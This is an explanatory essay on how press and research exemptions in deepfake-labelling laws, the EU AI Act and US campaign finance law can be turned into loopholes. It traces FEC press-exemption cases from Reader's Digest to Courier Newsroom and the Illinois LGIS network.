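# How Exemptions for Journalism and Research Become Loopholes in AI Rules

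## What an exemption does and when it becomes a loophole

An exemption, or carve-out, is a clause that frees a named person, activity or purpose from a rule. Disclosure rules, which require people to label content that AI has made or altered, tend to exempt journalism. Safety rules, which require AI developers to assess, document or reduce the risks of their systems, tend to exempt research. Both kinds of rule are recent. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that falsely appears to show real people or events, and Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* counted 28 US states that had laws on deepfakes in political communications by 9 January 2026. The labelling duties in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, began to apply on 2 August 2026. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin,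 2026) reported that these duties bind both the companies that make AI systems and those that use them.

An exemption becomes a loophole when people whom lawmakers did not mean to exempt use it while staying within its wording. Suppose a campaign uses an AI tool to make a clip in which the rival candidate appears to admit taking a bribe, and posts it sixty days before the vote. Under Vermont's 2026 law, which State and Federal Communications (2026) summarises, the clip must carry a statement that it shows "speech or conduct that did not occur". Suppose a website with a newspaper-like name then posts the same clip. Alabama's deepfake statute, in the text that the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, does not apply to a website that "routinely carries news and commentary of general interest" and runs such a clip as part of a bona fide newscast, interview, documentary or on-the-spot report,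 provided the site acknowledges that there are questions about the clip's authenticity. That acknowledgement is much weaker than a statement that the event never happened, so the exemption would help a campaign whose friends own the site.

### The parts of an exemption

Five things determine the outcome for the two posts. The first is a rule with a trigger, which in Vermont is deceptive synthetic media about an election within 90 days of the vote. The second is an exempt class, here news publishers. The third is the test for belonging to that class, which in Alabama depends on words like "routinely" and "bona fide". The fourth is who applies the test, and the fifth is what happens to a party that fails it.

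No official certifies a website as news before it posts a video. The publisher decides for itself whether it qualifies, and others can challenge that decision only afterwards. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* describes three ways this can happen under Montana's law. A candidate falsely depicted in an unlabelled deepfake can ask a court to stop its distribution. The state's commissioner of political practices can investigate a complaint and impose a fine of up to $500 for an initial violation. Repeat offenders face criminal prosecution, with up to two years in prison for a felony conviction after three violations. Three different officials could therefore decide whether the same website counts as news, and they might disagree.

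### Why lawmakers exempt news and research

Journalists have to show a fake to report on it. A labelling rule without an exemption could punish both the campaign that made a deepfake and the newsroom that exposed it, and the public would learn less about the deepfake and its source.

Free speech is the other reason for exemptions, and in the United States it also affects whether a law survives in court. Courts there require limits on political speech to serve a compelling purpose and restrict as little expression as possible. Several deepfake laws have already failed in court, including Hawaii's in 2026. A federal judge blocked California's AB 2839 in October 2024 on First Amendment grounds, and a court later struck down a companion law, AB 2655, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. An exemption for news narrows a statute, which probably improves its chances in court but does not guarantee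 that it will survive. Georgia's legislators said they aimed to protect the "utmost rights to both free and fair elections and freedom of speech" (quoted in Littau, 2026).

The EU AI Act exempts research because, according to *Recital 25* in its explanatory preamble, the law should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research and development. The exemption's timing suggests another reason. Most of the Act's duties apply when a system is placed on the market (first made available in the EU) or put into service (supplied for first use for its intended purpose). Before then, the public has little contact with the system and little to fear from it. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* is consistent with this reason, since it exempts research and testing before either event, but that exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, where outsiders do encounter the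 system.

### Two errors and four tests

An exemption can go wrong in two ways. It can exempt someone the rule was meant to cover, such as a political consultant who puts local sports scores on a website and then uses it to publish deepfakes. It can also leave out someone it was meant to protect, such as a freelance reporter who debunks a fake video on a personal account and has no regular publication to point to. Tightening the definition of news to exclude the consultant also makes it harder for the freelancer to qualify, unless lawmakers find a test that tells the two apart.

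They have four main kinds of test to choose from:

- An entity test depends on who is acting, as when Alabama's clause asks whether a website routinely carries news.
- An activity test depends on what the party is doing, as when the same clause asks whether the clip ran in a bona fide newscast.
- A purpose test depends on the aim, as when the EU AI Act exempts systems built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.
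- An editorial-control test depends on human responsibility for the content, as when the EU AI Act drops the label on AI-written text about public matters if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Drafters often combine the four tests, as Alabama's did, and as US campaign finance law does by requiring both that an organisation be a press entity and that it act as one. None of the four is clearly best, and each has its own weakness. An official can check an entity test from public facts, but a party with money can acquire the features the test looks for. An activity test depends on conduct rather than on the organisation, so an official has to judge what real news coverage looks like. A purpose test depends on something the party knows far better than the regulator does and can describe as it likes. Editorial control can amount to no more than a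 quick glance and a name at the bottom of the page.

The model state law from Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, has an entity test for websites and periodicals that routinely carry news. It does not require a bona fide newscast, but the publication must clearly state that the media is not accurate. This makes the exemption easier to qualify for and less useful to abuse, because the disclosure removes most of the deception.

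### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Lawyers have long distinguished lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion. Painter (2024), in *Avoision*, illustrates the difference with tax. Someone who moves to a low-tax country avoids tax, while someone who lies to the authorities about where they live evades it. A taxpayer who structures a transaction to look like one thing on paper when it is economically another falls between the two, and may or may not be breaking the law.

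Painter traces "avoision", the word for that middle zone, to *Tax Avoision*, a 1979 essay collection from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, though the word is often credited to the legal scholar Leo Katz. Katz applied it well beyond tax in his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains*. The Kirkus review of the book quotes him on acts "hovering in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion".

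Scholars disagree about how bad avoision is. Katz holds that it is part of any formal system of morality, and that lawyers who work around a rule are only using the formal character of law. Painter describes it as conduct "highly likely, but not certain, to be illegal", and regards it as a danger when government lawyers practise it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses a narrower definition that suits exemptions better, under which conduct counts as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. But nobody knows for certain whether a clever arrangement complies with the letter of the law until a court has ruled. The owners of the website in the example may not know for months whether it is a lawful publisher or an unlabelled campaign outlet.

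Yew and colleagues sort avoision of the EU AI Act into three tiers, according to which part of the law a firm works on.

Scope comes first because a firm outside the law's scope has no obligations under it. A company might have a person pass on its model's advice to customers, then argue that the product no longer has the autonomy mentioned in the Act's definition of an AI system. Seed producers did something similar when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and chemicals to induce mutations instead, and got similar crops without the regulation.

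A firm that claims an exemption accepts that the law covers AI like its own but argues that a clause, such as one for scientific research or open-source release, frees it. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules.

In the last tier, the firm stays regulated but aims for a category with fewer duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and adds duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A developer therefore has a reason to stop training just short of that threshold, or to distil a smaller model from a larger one. Chrysler did something similar when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules.

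The same distinction applies to labelling laws. If a law covers only AI-made media, a campaign could stay outside its scope by cutting real footage misleadingly with ordinary editing software. It could also use an exemption by publishing through a friendly news site. Closing the exemption would not prevent the misleading edits.

The taxonomy is mostly a set of hypotheses. Yew and colleagues argue from analogies in other fields because, they say, little avoision of the Act has been documented so far and courts have yet to interpret it. Their proposals for closing the gaps, mainly through technical standards and clearer definitions, have the same basis.

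Katz's *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) argues that better drafting cannot remove loopholes altogether, because most of them do not come from a mismatch between a rule's text and its purpose, as is usually thought. Katz uses voting to illustrate this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One result is that a person who controls the order of votes can often steer the outcome without breaking any rule. *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) extends the point with formal proofs that every reasonable legal system can be manipulated by schemes that involve no lie and no breach. It adds that anti-evasion rules can have only limited success. Drafters and regulators can still change how much a scheme costs and how often people use it, which these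 results do not address.

### When relabelling pays

Relabelling means changing how one describes or organises an activity so that it fits an exemption, while its substance stays the same. A firm that cares only about money gains by it when

K > c + pF

Here K is the compliance cost the firm saves, and c is the cost of qualifying for the exemption, for example by setting up a separate research unit or running a news page. p is the probability that someone challenges the label and wins, and F is the penalty if they do. Relabelling is profitable as long as p is below (K − c)/F.

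A high published estimate of K is 400,000 euros, for a small business with a turnover of 10 million euros and one high-risk AI product. It comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. Yew and colleagues cite the figure as a motive for avoision. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), whose research Mueller drew on, objected. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) put the cost of an entirely new quality management system at 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus 71,400 a year for upkeep, and noted that firms that already have one pay less. So 400,000 is near the top of the range, and many firms would save far less by relabelling.

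Suppose c is 50,000 euros, a figure chosen only for illustration. The EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* caps F at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of most duties on companies. Relabelling pays while p is below about 2.3% if F is 15 million euros, or below 35% if F is 1 million.

For small firms the sum comes out very differently. For them, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. Mueller's business with 10 million euros of turnover therefore risks at most 300,000, which is less than the 350,000 it would save. On the bare formula it should relabel even if it is sure to lose. That overstates things, since a regulator who wins would presumably make the firm comply as well, and then the firm saves nothing. If losing means paying K after all, the threshold becomes (K − c)/(K + F). With c at 50,000 euros, relabelling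 pays while p stays below these values:

| Penalty (F) | K = €400,000 | K = €400,000, and the loser must then comply | K = €193,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 million | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| €1 million | 35% | 25% | 14% |
| €300,000 | any p | 50% | 48% |

Actual fines may well be smaller than the maximums, because authorities must weigh how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional or negligent. A firm with an arguable claim to an exemption would presumably plead an honest mistake. Lower fines raise all of these thresholds.

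Penalties under US state disclosure rules can be so low that a campaign can leave off the label and pay, without needing an exemption. A survey for the Wyoming Legislature (2024) found that Arizona charged $10 for each day that content ran without a disclosure, or $600 for sixty days, and Colorado charged at least $100 plus 10% of the money spent on distribution. Campaigns have more reason to relabel content to fit an exemption where penalties are heavier, as in Montana, where they include court orders and prison terms.

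The remaining term, p, is the chance that anyone challenges the label multiplied by the chance that the challenge succeeds. Even a high chance that a challenge would succeed may not deter people. The Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* recounts that in 2013 a senior official of a Big Four accounting firm told a British parliamentary committee that the firm would sell tax schemes it gave only a 25% chance of surviving in court. Such a scheme would lose three out of four challenges, but if the authorities contest only one scheme in fifty, p is 1.5%, and relabelling pays even against a fine of 15 million euros.

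Clear tests raise the chance that a challenge succeeds. The European Commission has been working on such tests through draft guidelines on the Act's labelling duties (Paul, Weiss, 2026). Whether anyone brings a challenge depends on budgets and political will, and the Act leaves much of that to the member states. Without enforcement, p is zero, and relabelling is worthwhile whenever it costs less than compliance, however large the statutory fine.

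## The press exemption in US campaign finance law

American officials have had to decide who counts as the press since 1974, when Congress added a press exemption to the Federal Election Campaign Act. The act regulates contributions, which are gifts of money or anything else of value made "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office", and expenditures, which are payments made for the same purpose. Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates. A group that raises or spends enough on elections can become a political committee, which must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces the law, and report its donors and spending.

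These definitions would cover a newspaper's endorsement, which costs money to print and is worth something to the candidate. Under the *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1974*, anyone who spent more than $1,000 in a year advocating the election or defeat of a particular candidate risked a fine of up to $25,000 and a year in prison. A large newspaper could have passed that limit with a few editorials.

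The exemption, now in section 30101(9)(B)(i) of title 52 of the US Code, excludes such costs from the definition of an expenditure. It covers "any news story, commentary, or editorial" that a broadcaster, newspaper, magazine or other periodical distributes through its facilities, unless a political party, political committee or candidate owns or controls those facilities. FEC regulations add that the same costs are not contributions. The costs also do not count towards making a publisher a political committee, and the publisher does not have to report them.

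A parallel clause, section 30104(f)(3)(B)(i), exempts a station's news, commentary and editorials from the rules on "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite messages that name a candidate shortly before an election. Whoever pays for such messages may have to report the cost. The exemption again does not apply if a party, committee or candidate owns or controls the station.

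Congress left little explanation of the press exemption. In the report that accompanied the bill, *Federal election campaign act, amendments of 1974* (1974), the Committee on House Administration wanted the press and broadcasters to keep an "unfettered right" to report and comment on campaigns. The report does not discuss how to tell a newspaper from something that resembles one.

The exemption now matters less to a company that only wants to express its views. The Supreme Court struck down the $1,000 cap in 1976, and since its 2010 decision in *Citizens United* corporations have been free to spend on elections independently of candidates. But a corporation that coordinates its message with a candidate may be making an illegal contribution, and one that spends independently may have to disclose it. Neither rule applies to an exempt publisher.

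### The test

The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on a complaint against the online publisher Courier Newsroom sets out the three questions the FEC asks.

Neither the statute nor the regulations define "press entity". To decide whether an organisation is one, the FEC looks at whether it regularly produces news stories, commentary or editorials, and no single fact settles the matter. The FEC does not consider viewpoint, so an outlet can be biased and openly urge people to vote against a candidate and still qualify. This entity test is fairly easy to pass for anyone prepared to keep publishing.

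A press entity does not qualify for the exemption if a political party, political committee or candidate owns or controls it. One owned by a union, an advocacy group or a rich donor can still qualify.

To decide whether an organisation is carrying out a legitimate press function in the activity at issue, the FEC considers whether the material is available to the general public and whether it resembles, in form, what the organisation ordinarily issues. The FEC tests the activity because a real newspaper can also do campaign work.

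None of the three questions is about motive, although a payment's motive determines whether it is a contribution. A publisher who started a publication to win an election can therefore pass the test.

### Outlets that politicians own

An outlet under political control can still claim the exemption for its news stories, but not for commentary or editorials. Under the regulation, which appears in the eCFR (the government's online text of the rules) as *News story, commentary, or editorial by the media*, the story must be a "bona fide news account" in a publication of general circulation or on a licensed broadcaster. It must also belong to a general pattern of campaign coverage that gives "reasonably equal coverage to all opposing candidates" in the area.

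Andy Mayberry, a candidate for Congress in Arkansas, co-owned a company that published a local newspaper and a monthly magazine, and he wrote opinion columns for both. He asked the FEC for an advisory opinion, a formal answer on whether a planned activity is lawful. The FEC's *AO 2005-07* (2005) treated the newspaper's election stories as exempt because they were bona fide news and part of reasonably equal coverage, but it did not exempt his columns. A column with his name and photograph, distributed to voters in his district within 120 days of an election, would be an illegal corporate contribution to his own campaign. An unsigned column that mentioned no candidate or party would fall outside that rule, even within the 120 days.

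This branch requires much more of officials than the ordinary test does, because they must compare the coverage of every candidate and judge whether an account is news or advertising. In an opinion written when these rules were still proposals, the FEC could say only that the answer would depend on the facts of each case.

### Where the test came from

The questions about control and press function come from a dispute over a videotape. In February 1980 *Reader's Digest* published an article on the 1969 accident at Chappaquiddick, in which Senator Edward Kennedy drove off a bridge and his passenger died. Kennedy was running for president by the time the article appeared. The magazine had hired an engineer to reconstruct the accident, and it sent television networks and other media the issue, his study and six copies of a tape showing a computer re-enactment. NBC broadcast 12 seconds of the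 tape. After a complaint, the FEC found reason to believe that distributing the tape was an illegal corporate expenditure and sent the publisher 15 questions. The publisher sued to stop the investigation.

In *Reader's Digest Ass'n v. Federal Election Com'n*, Leval (1981) refused to stop the FEC's investigation but confined it to two stages. The FEC may first ask only whether a party or candidate owns the outlet, and whether the outlet was acting as press when it distributed the material. It may ask about sources, research, motivation or connections with a campaign only if the exemption does not apply. Judge Leval thought that about half of the FEC's 15 questions were proper, but that none directly addressed the crucial point, which was whether the magazine had sent out the tape to publicise one of its issues.

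To show why press function had to matter, Leval imagined a partisan newspaper that hires "an army of incognito propaganda distributors" on Election Day to denounce a candidate on street corners, while sound trucks blare the same message. On a technical reading, this is a news story distributed through a newspaper's facilities, so the statute's wording would protect it. Leval concluded that the exemption would not cover it, because it has nothing to do with selling newspapers. This is a loophole in the strict sense, and he closed it by reading a limit into the statute.

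Leval worried that a newspaper relying on a secret source for damaging articles about a president would have to explain itself to the government, and the two-stage inquiry protects it from that. But the inquiry also protects a campaign that sets up a news site as a front. The best evidence against the campaign would be internal plans and messages to the candidate's staff, and the FEC cannot demand those until it has shown that the exemption does not apply. This lowers p, the chance that a challenge succeeds, in the earlier formula for when relabelling is worthwhile.

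Another Kennedy case soon tested what counts as a press function. Phillips Publishing put out *The Pink Sheet on the Left*, a conservative newsletter with about 14,000 subscribers at $39 a year. In 1980 it mailed existing and potential subscribers a package that attacked Kennedy and included a "Teddy Kennedy Opinion Poll" on the order form. His campaign complained, and the FEC ordered two of the company's officers to answer questions. In *Federal Elec. Com'n v. Phillips Pub., Inc* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the exemption applied because looking for subscribers is part of a publisher's normal business. Political mail to people who don't subscribe can therefore be press activity if it also sells the publication.

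### The special edition that failed

Massachusetts Citizens for Life, an anti-abortion group, had published a newsletter three to eight times a year since 1973, and no issue had gone to more than 6,000 people. Before the September 1978 primaries, it printed more than 100,000 copies of a "Special Edition" headlined "EVERYTHING YOU NEED TO KNOW TO VOTE PRO-LIFE". The edition listed the positions of about 400 candidates and included photographs of 13, all of whom agreed with the group. It also had a coupon that readers could cut out and take to the polls. The group paid the $9,812.76 cost from its general funds.

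The group argued that the edition was another issue of its newsletter, and the trial court agreed. According to the FEC's account of the ruling, the judge treated the voting records as news and the call to vote as an editorial, and found the edition similar to regular issues in size, format and content.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986). It assumed for the sake of argument that the ordinary newsletter was exempt, and then looked at how the group had made and distributed this edition:

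- An officer from outside the newsletter's staff had edited it.
- It went to an audience 20 times the usual size, most of whom had never received the newsletter.
- It did not carry the newsletter's masthead.
- It had no genuine issue number. The copy that the FEC received had "Volume 5, No. 3, 1978" on it, apparently in handwriting, but the real Volume 5, No. 3 had come out in 1977.

The group objected that these were superficial matters of form. The Court answered that such factors, taken together, distinguish campaign flyers from regular publications. Without them, any company or union with an in-house newsletter could spend without limit on campaign material.

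Both sides were partly right. Most of the features on the list are easy to acquire. A group that wanted its next voter guide to qualify could use its regular staff, print the masthead and number the issue properly. The audience is harder to fake, because a campaign flyer is meant to reach people who do not already read the newsletter. Under Phillips, though, a group that combines its flyer with a subscription form might still qualify.

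The group still won its case on First Amendment grounds, even though the press exemption did not cover it. The Court held that the ban on corporate spending was unconstitutional as applied to a small non-profit that was formed to promote political ideas and raised money through things like bake sales and raffles.

### From periodicals to websites

The 1974 wording lists only broadcasters and periodicals, and for some time the FEC was strict about newsletters. In 1989 it told the Maine Right to Life Committee that a group distributing a free bimonthly newsletter was not in the news media business. Nearly everything on the internet was free, so a free publication could no longer be assumed to come from an amateur or a campaigner.

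In 2000 the FEC accepted a company that ran a network of specialised news websites as a press entity. Fired Up was a harder case. It ran progressive blogs covering Maryland, Missouri, Washington state and national politics, and the blogs mixed original posts with quotations and links. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FEC says political Web log exempt from campaign law* (2005) reported that the commissioners unanimously found the blogs exempt. The FEC's *AO 2005-16* relied on Fired Up's production of many of the stories and its day-to-day control of all the content. It compared readers' comments to letters to the editor. In a concurrence, two commissioners repeated the Supreme Court's warning about unlimited spending through in-house publications.

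In April 2006 the FEC wrote the change into its regulations, which now cover websites and "any Internet or electronic publication", and explained that the exemption applies to news and commentary in any medium. This removed one kind of error, since an online newspaper no longer had to argue that it was a periodical. It also meant that people could no longer be excluded because of their medium, even though a website costs much less than a printing press.

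Shapiro (2006), in *Corporate Media Power, Corruption, and the Media Exemption*, thought that the FEC was already applying the test too leniently, and cited a radio programme created by the National Rifle Association. He proposed that the courts exclude endorsements from the exemption. That would weaken the incentive to set up a front, but it would also affect every newspaper that endorses a candidate. The 1974 committee said it wanted to protect comment on campaigns.

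### Two answers to Melothé

In 2008 Melothé, a company that built technology for websites, asked the FEC about a plan for an internet television station. The station would broadcast every day from a federal candidate's campaign headquarters, and might cover a single candidate for months. It would probably support only Democrats. Hosts would ask viewers to send money to the candidate, and the programmes would include a daily briefing for campaign volunteers. Melothé would pay for the station, hoped to earn money from advertising and merchandise, and promised to keep editorial control.

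FEC lawyers prepared two drafts dated 13 November 2008, *Draft B AO 2008-14* (2008) and *Draft C AO 2008-14* (2008), which reached opposite results from the same facts.

| Question | Draft B: mostly exempt | Draft C: not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Is Melothé a press entity? | Yes. It would regularly produce interviews, daily reports and commentary. | No. It was a technology company that hoped to become one. |
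| Does a candidate control it? | No, on the company's word. | Perhaps. It could hardly do this work without direction from the campaign. The draft leaves the point open. |
| Is it acting as press? | Mostly. The programmes would be free to the public and similar in form to its other planned output. | No. It would be a "press arm" of the campaign. |
| What about volunteer briefings? | Covering the campaign's own briefings could be news. Giving the briefings would be campaign work. | They are a sign that the whole venture is campaign work. |
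| What about fundraising? | Hosts may occasionally ask for donations. A permanent link to a donation page is not exempt. | Regular appeals would make the station a fundraising arm of the campaign. |

The drafts cite many of the same precedents but differ in how they apply them. Draft B tests each activity in the plan separately and excludes the ones that fail. Draft C considers the purpose of the venture as a whole and reads each activity in that light. It distinguishes Fired Up on the ground that its blogs, though partisan, promoted no specific candidate and took no active part in a campaign.

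Draft B's approach works poorly for any new outlet. The Supreme Court could compare the Special Edition with five years of newsletters, but Melothé had not broadcast anything, so the lawyers compared its planned programmes with its own plan, a test almost any new outlet would pass. Draft C avoids this problem, but under its approach a start-up that really did want to follow one campaign from the inside, and make money from it, would have trouble qualifying. Officials would also have to decide when sympathetic coverage becomes campaigning.

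The FEC followed Draft B. Its summary, *AO 2008-14* (2009), repeats the limits on briefings and donation links. A company could thus pay for a daily broadcast from a candidate's headquarters in support of that candidate, as long as it kept to a few specific limits.

### Partial exemptions and missing reasons

The FEC applied the same method to the comedian Stephen Colbert, who planned to form a political committee and feature it on his Viacom-owned television show. *AO 2011-11* (2011) treated material within the show as press activity, but the exemption did not cover advertisements that Viacom made for the committee to use outside the show, or the cost of running the committee. The committee had to report both as contributions from Viacom. The same staff and equipment could be used for exempt and non-exempt work, as with Leval's sound trucks. An alternative draft, *AO 2011-11 Draft C* (2011),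 would have exempted all of Viacom's costs connected with the committee.

Ethiq, a company with a website and an app, planned to use an algorithm to choose political news for each user based on opinions the user had entered, so different users could see different material. In *AO 2016-01* (2016), the FEC still considered the material available to the general public and found that personalisation did not change its journalistic nature. Ethiq had made the decision easier by promising to employ journalists, keep ultimate editorial control of their work, and neither support candidates nor work with them on content. The opinion does not settle the harder case of a personalised feed without those promises.

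By 2025 the commissioners could no longer agree on the test. The Government Accountability Institute, a non-profit that investigates what it calls "crony capitalism", asked whether the press exemption covered its books, articles, documentaries, podcasts and broadcast appearances. It had published at least 16 books, and in 2024 its staff made 181 media appearances from its own studio. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2025-04* (2025) concluded that all of this was exempt, but said that no four commissioners, the number needed to approve an opinion, had agreed on a reason.

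The FEC's *AO 2025-04 (Government Accountability Institute) Draft A* (2025) found that the institute passed each of the usual tests. The FEC's *AO 2025-04 (Government Accountability Institute) Draft B* (2025) called deciding such cases one by one "a thorny endeavor". It considered it enough that the institute's output consisted of news stories, commentaries or editorials and that no party, committee or candidate owned or controlled the institute. It did not ask whether the institute was a press entity or was performing a press function. According to the FEC's *Certification* (2025) of the votes, Commissioners Broussard and Lindenbaum supported Draft A, Commissioners Dickerson and Trainor supported Draft B, and each draft failed 2–2.

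The choice made no difference for this institute. It would matter a lot for a company that had never published anything and wanted to start a month before an election, because Draft B contains no obvious ground for refusing it the exemption. The sound trucks would also be hard to exclude, since their broadcasts could pass as news stories or commentary.

Other groups may rely on the 2025 opinion if their activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the institute's. There is no agreed reason for the opinion, so they have to guess which aspects are material.

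## Political groups that claimed to be news outlets

In June 2019 Tara McGowan, a Democratic strategist who ran the digital strategy non-profit Acronym, wrote a memo about persuading voters with local news. She thought Democrats were losing ground online while they spent heavily on television and radio. She wrote that paying to show news stories to chosen voters had worked much better than ready-made advertisements.

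Her plan was for Courier Newsroom, a company that already existed, to have news sites in Virginia, Arizona, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida, states she had picked "because of their importance politically". The company would talk to Democratic campaigns about possible stories and aim its articles at "strategic segments of voters".

### Courier Newsroom

Courier was a for-profit company set up in March 2019. Acronym held a majority of it, and McGowan was chief executive of both. Before the 2020 election it paid Facebook to show its articles to users in particular places. The FEC's lawyers later went through Facebook's public archive of advertisements and picked out examples:

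- An article on Max Rose, a New York congressman, repeated almost word for word a press release from the day before. Courier spent between $9,000 and $10,500 on it, and 99% of the users who saw it were in New York.
- An article on federal telehealth money that Abigail Spanberger had announced for central Virginia cost $16,000 to $18,000 to promote, and ran until election day.
- A profile of Hiral Tipirneni, a candidate in Arizona, covered an ethics investigation of her opponent and linked to her campaign's website. Courier spent $13,000 to $15,000 on it in the last two weeks.
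- A similar article on Mark Kelly, who was running for the Senate in Arizona, cost $5,000 to $6,000.

Courier spent at least $43,000 on four articles. The lawyers found that the overwhelming majority of the content Courier promoted named a Democratic candidate for federal office or that candidate's opponent, and that Courier paid to promote almost nothing unrelated to the election.

Americans for Public Trust, a conservative group, complained to the FEC in September 2020 that Courier was an unregistered political committee and should have been disclosing its donors and spending.

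Courier's lawyer, Berkon (2020), replied that it had eight publications and nearly 50 reporters and editors, some of them from *The New York Times* and *Vice*. Berkon said that Acronym had no say in what they published, that Courier bought advertising because local journalism could no longer pay for itself, and that the memo described a different venture that had never started. The FEC's lawyers did not accept that the memo was about a different venture. McGowan had written it three months after Courier was incorporated and had described Courier's Virginia site as already running, and Courier's later sites matched her list of states.

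In January 2022 the FEC's lawyers thought that Courier may have been formed at least partly to help certain candidates win. They wrote that the memo, taken at face value, arguably made all of Courier's operating costs campaign spending. They still recommended dismissal, because in earlier cases the FEC had looked at "what an entity regularly does, not why it does it", and Courier regularly published news. It hired experienced journalists and covered subjects other than elections, even in the week before the vote. The lawyers warned that a test based on purpose would have "far-reaching consequences".

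The lawyers' second finding, that Courier was performing a press function, is harder to defend. Anyone could read the articles, and the lawyers saw no sign that staff produced, reviewed or distributed election stories differently from others. But their own Facebook figures showed a large difference in distribution. In the Massachusetts Citizens for Life case, the Supreme Court counted an unusually large audience against the Special Edition, so the lawyers could have questioned Courier's promotion without asking about anyone's motives. They mentioned the selective promotion but didn't pursue it, relying on the FEC's habit of reading "press function" broadly.

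### The commissioners' version

The commissioners voted 6–0 on 22 March 2022 to dismiss the case. According to the FEC's *MUR #7789*, the public record of the case, they also approved the lawyers' legal analysis, subject to edits from the office of Commissioner Sean Cooksey, a Republican. The final text, which Allen (2022), an FEC lawyer, sent to Courier's counsel, reaches the same result with much less about elections in it:

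| Subject | Lawyers' report, January 2022 | Commissioners' analysis, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Why Courier existed | Perhaps partly to support certain candidates | No finding |
| Articles on candidates | "Laudatory"; some "mimicked campaign communications" | "Numerous articles" featuring Democratic candidates |
| Paid promotion | "Selectively promoted" election stories, and almost no others | "Promoted" election stories; nothing about the others |
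| Motive | The FEC looks at what an entity does and not at why | Statement gone |

A footnote that survived the edits leaves the FEC free to examine electoral purpose in future cases. But the Courier decision contains little about Courier's purpose that a future complainant could cite.

A month later, in *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Sean J. Cooksey*, Cooksey argued that the FEC should stop asking whether a publisher is a press entity. His main objection was that the question unconstitutionally gives professional news companies a privilege that other speakers lack. He also thought it was unworkable now that platforms and individuals publish alongside newspapers. Under his proposal, the FEC would ask only whether a party, committee or candidate controls the publisher and whether the activity is a legitimate press function, which for him included publishing done "regularly or sporadically".

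I doubt Cooksey's version would guard against much misuse, though he believed it still would. A group that publishes once, just before an election, has no usual output for comparison, which was already the problem with Melothé.

### The fact that would have changed the result

Courier would have had a much harder time claiming the exemption if its owner had been a party, a candidate or a political committee. Its owner, Acronym, was a non-profit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers social welfare groups. The complaint described Acronym as working to elect progressive candidates. The lawyers answered that even if this was true, it did not make Acronym a political committee.

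If the outlet had counted as politically controlled, the stricter rule for such outlets would have applied, even with the same memo and Facebook spending. Its articles would probably have failed that rule, because they praised one side and were promoted with money in that side's districts.

The exemption also affects the outlet's owner. A group becomes a political committee when it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year on federal elections and its major purpose is federal campaigning. Because exempt costs do not count, a political non-profit could presumably put millions into a newsroom like Courier without coming closer to being a committee.

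In the 1980s the San Joaquin Valley Republican Associates, a group in California, published a newsletter called *"Republican' Spoken Here"*. According to Napoli (2025), in *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations*, the FEC treated the group as a political committee and refused it the exemption. The FEC found that the newsletter carried no real news stories, was funded by political donations rather than subscriptions, did not look like a periodical, did not give opponents equal coverage, and was "simply a communication dealing with the election of more republicans".

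The group later requested an advisory opinion, which also went against it. According to the FEC's later summary, the agency concluded in 1988 that a newspaper outside the exemption makes a contribution when it coordinates its comments on candidates with their campaigns.

The lawyers in the Courier case wrote that the FEC appeared never to have found that an organisation was not a press entity. Napoli's account of the newsletter and the FEC's 1989 answer to the Maine Right to Life Committee suggest that the lawyers were wrong, but they were right about the trend. Money could fix most of the newsletter's faults, and Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2019 that McGowan was raising $25 million for Courier.

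### The Illinois portal

Local Government Information Services (LGIS) runs a network of Illinois publications that present themselves as local news. Napoli describes a 2023 *Washington Post* investigation that found Republican campaigns had been using a private online portal to order coverage from LGIS. The campaigns could pitch stories, supply people to interview along with the questions, place announcements, and submit opinion pieces that any of about 30 sites would print verbatim.

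The FEC had already looked at LGIS and taken no action against it. A 2016 complaint concerned Tonia Khouri, a candidate for the House of Representatives. The network's newspapers had first arrived in voters' mailboxes just before the election. They contained a good deal of her campaign material and didn't disclose who owned them. Unlike Courier, LGIS was connected to a political committee through its owner and publisher, Dan Proft, who was also chairman and treasurer of Liberty Federal PAC.

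In 2019 the FEC dismissed the complaint because it had "insufficient information" about who owned and controlled the papers. It left that question open and did not consider whether the papers were performing a press function. Napoli calls this troubling because the FEC can compel people to produce records and complainants cannot. He concludes that the dismissal gives political groups a reason to make the ownership of their news outlets as convoluted as possible.

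I think he is right about this case. Even Judge Leval's two-stage inquiry allows questions about ownership from the start. Proft's two jobs did not prove that the committee controlled the papers, but they were a good reason to ask whether it did. The portal also raises a question that was not before the FEC in 2019, which is whether a campaign has some control over an outlet it doesn't own if it can order stories and have its own text printed unaltered.

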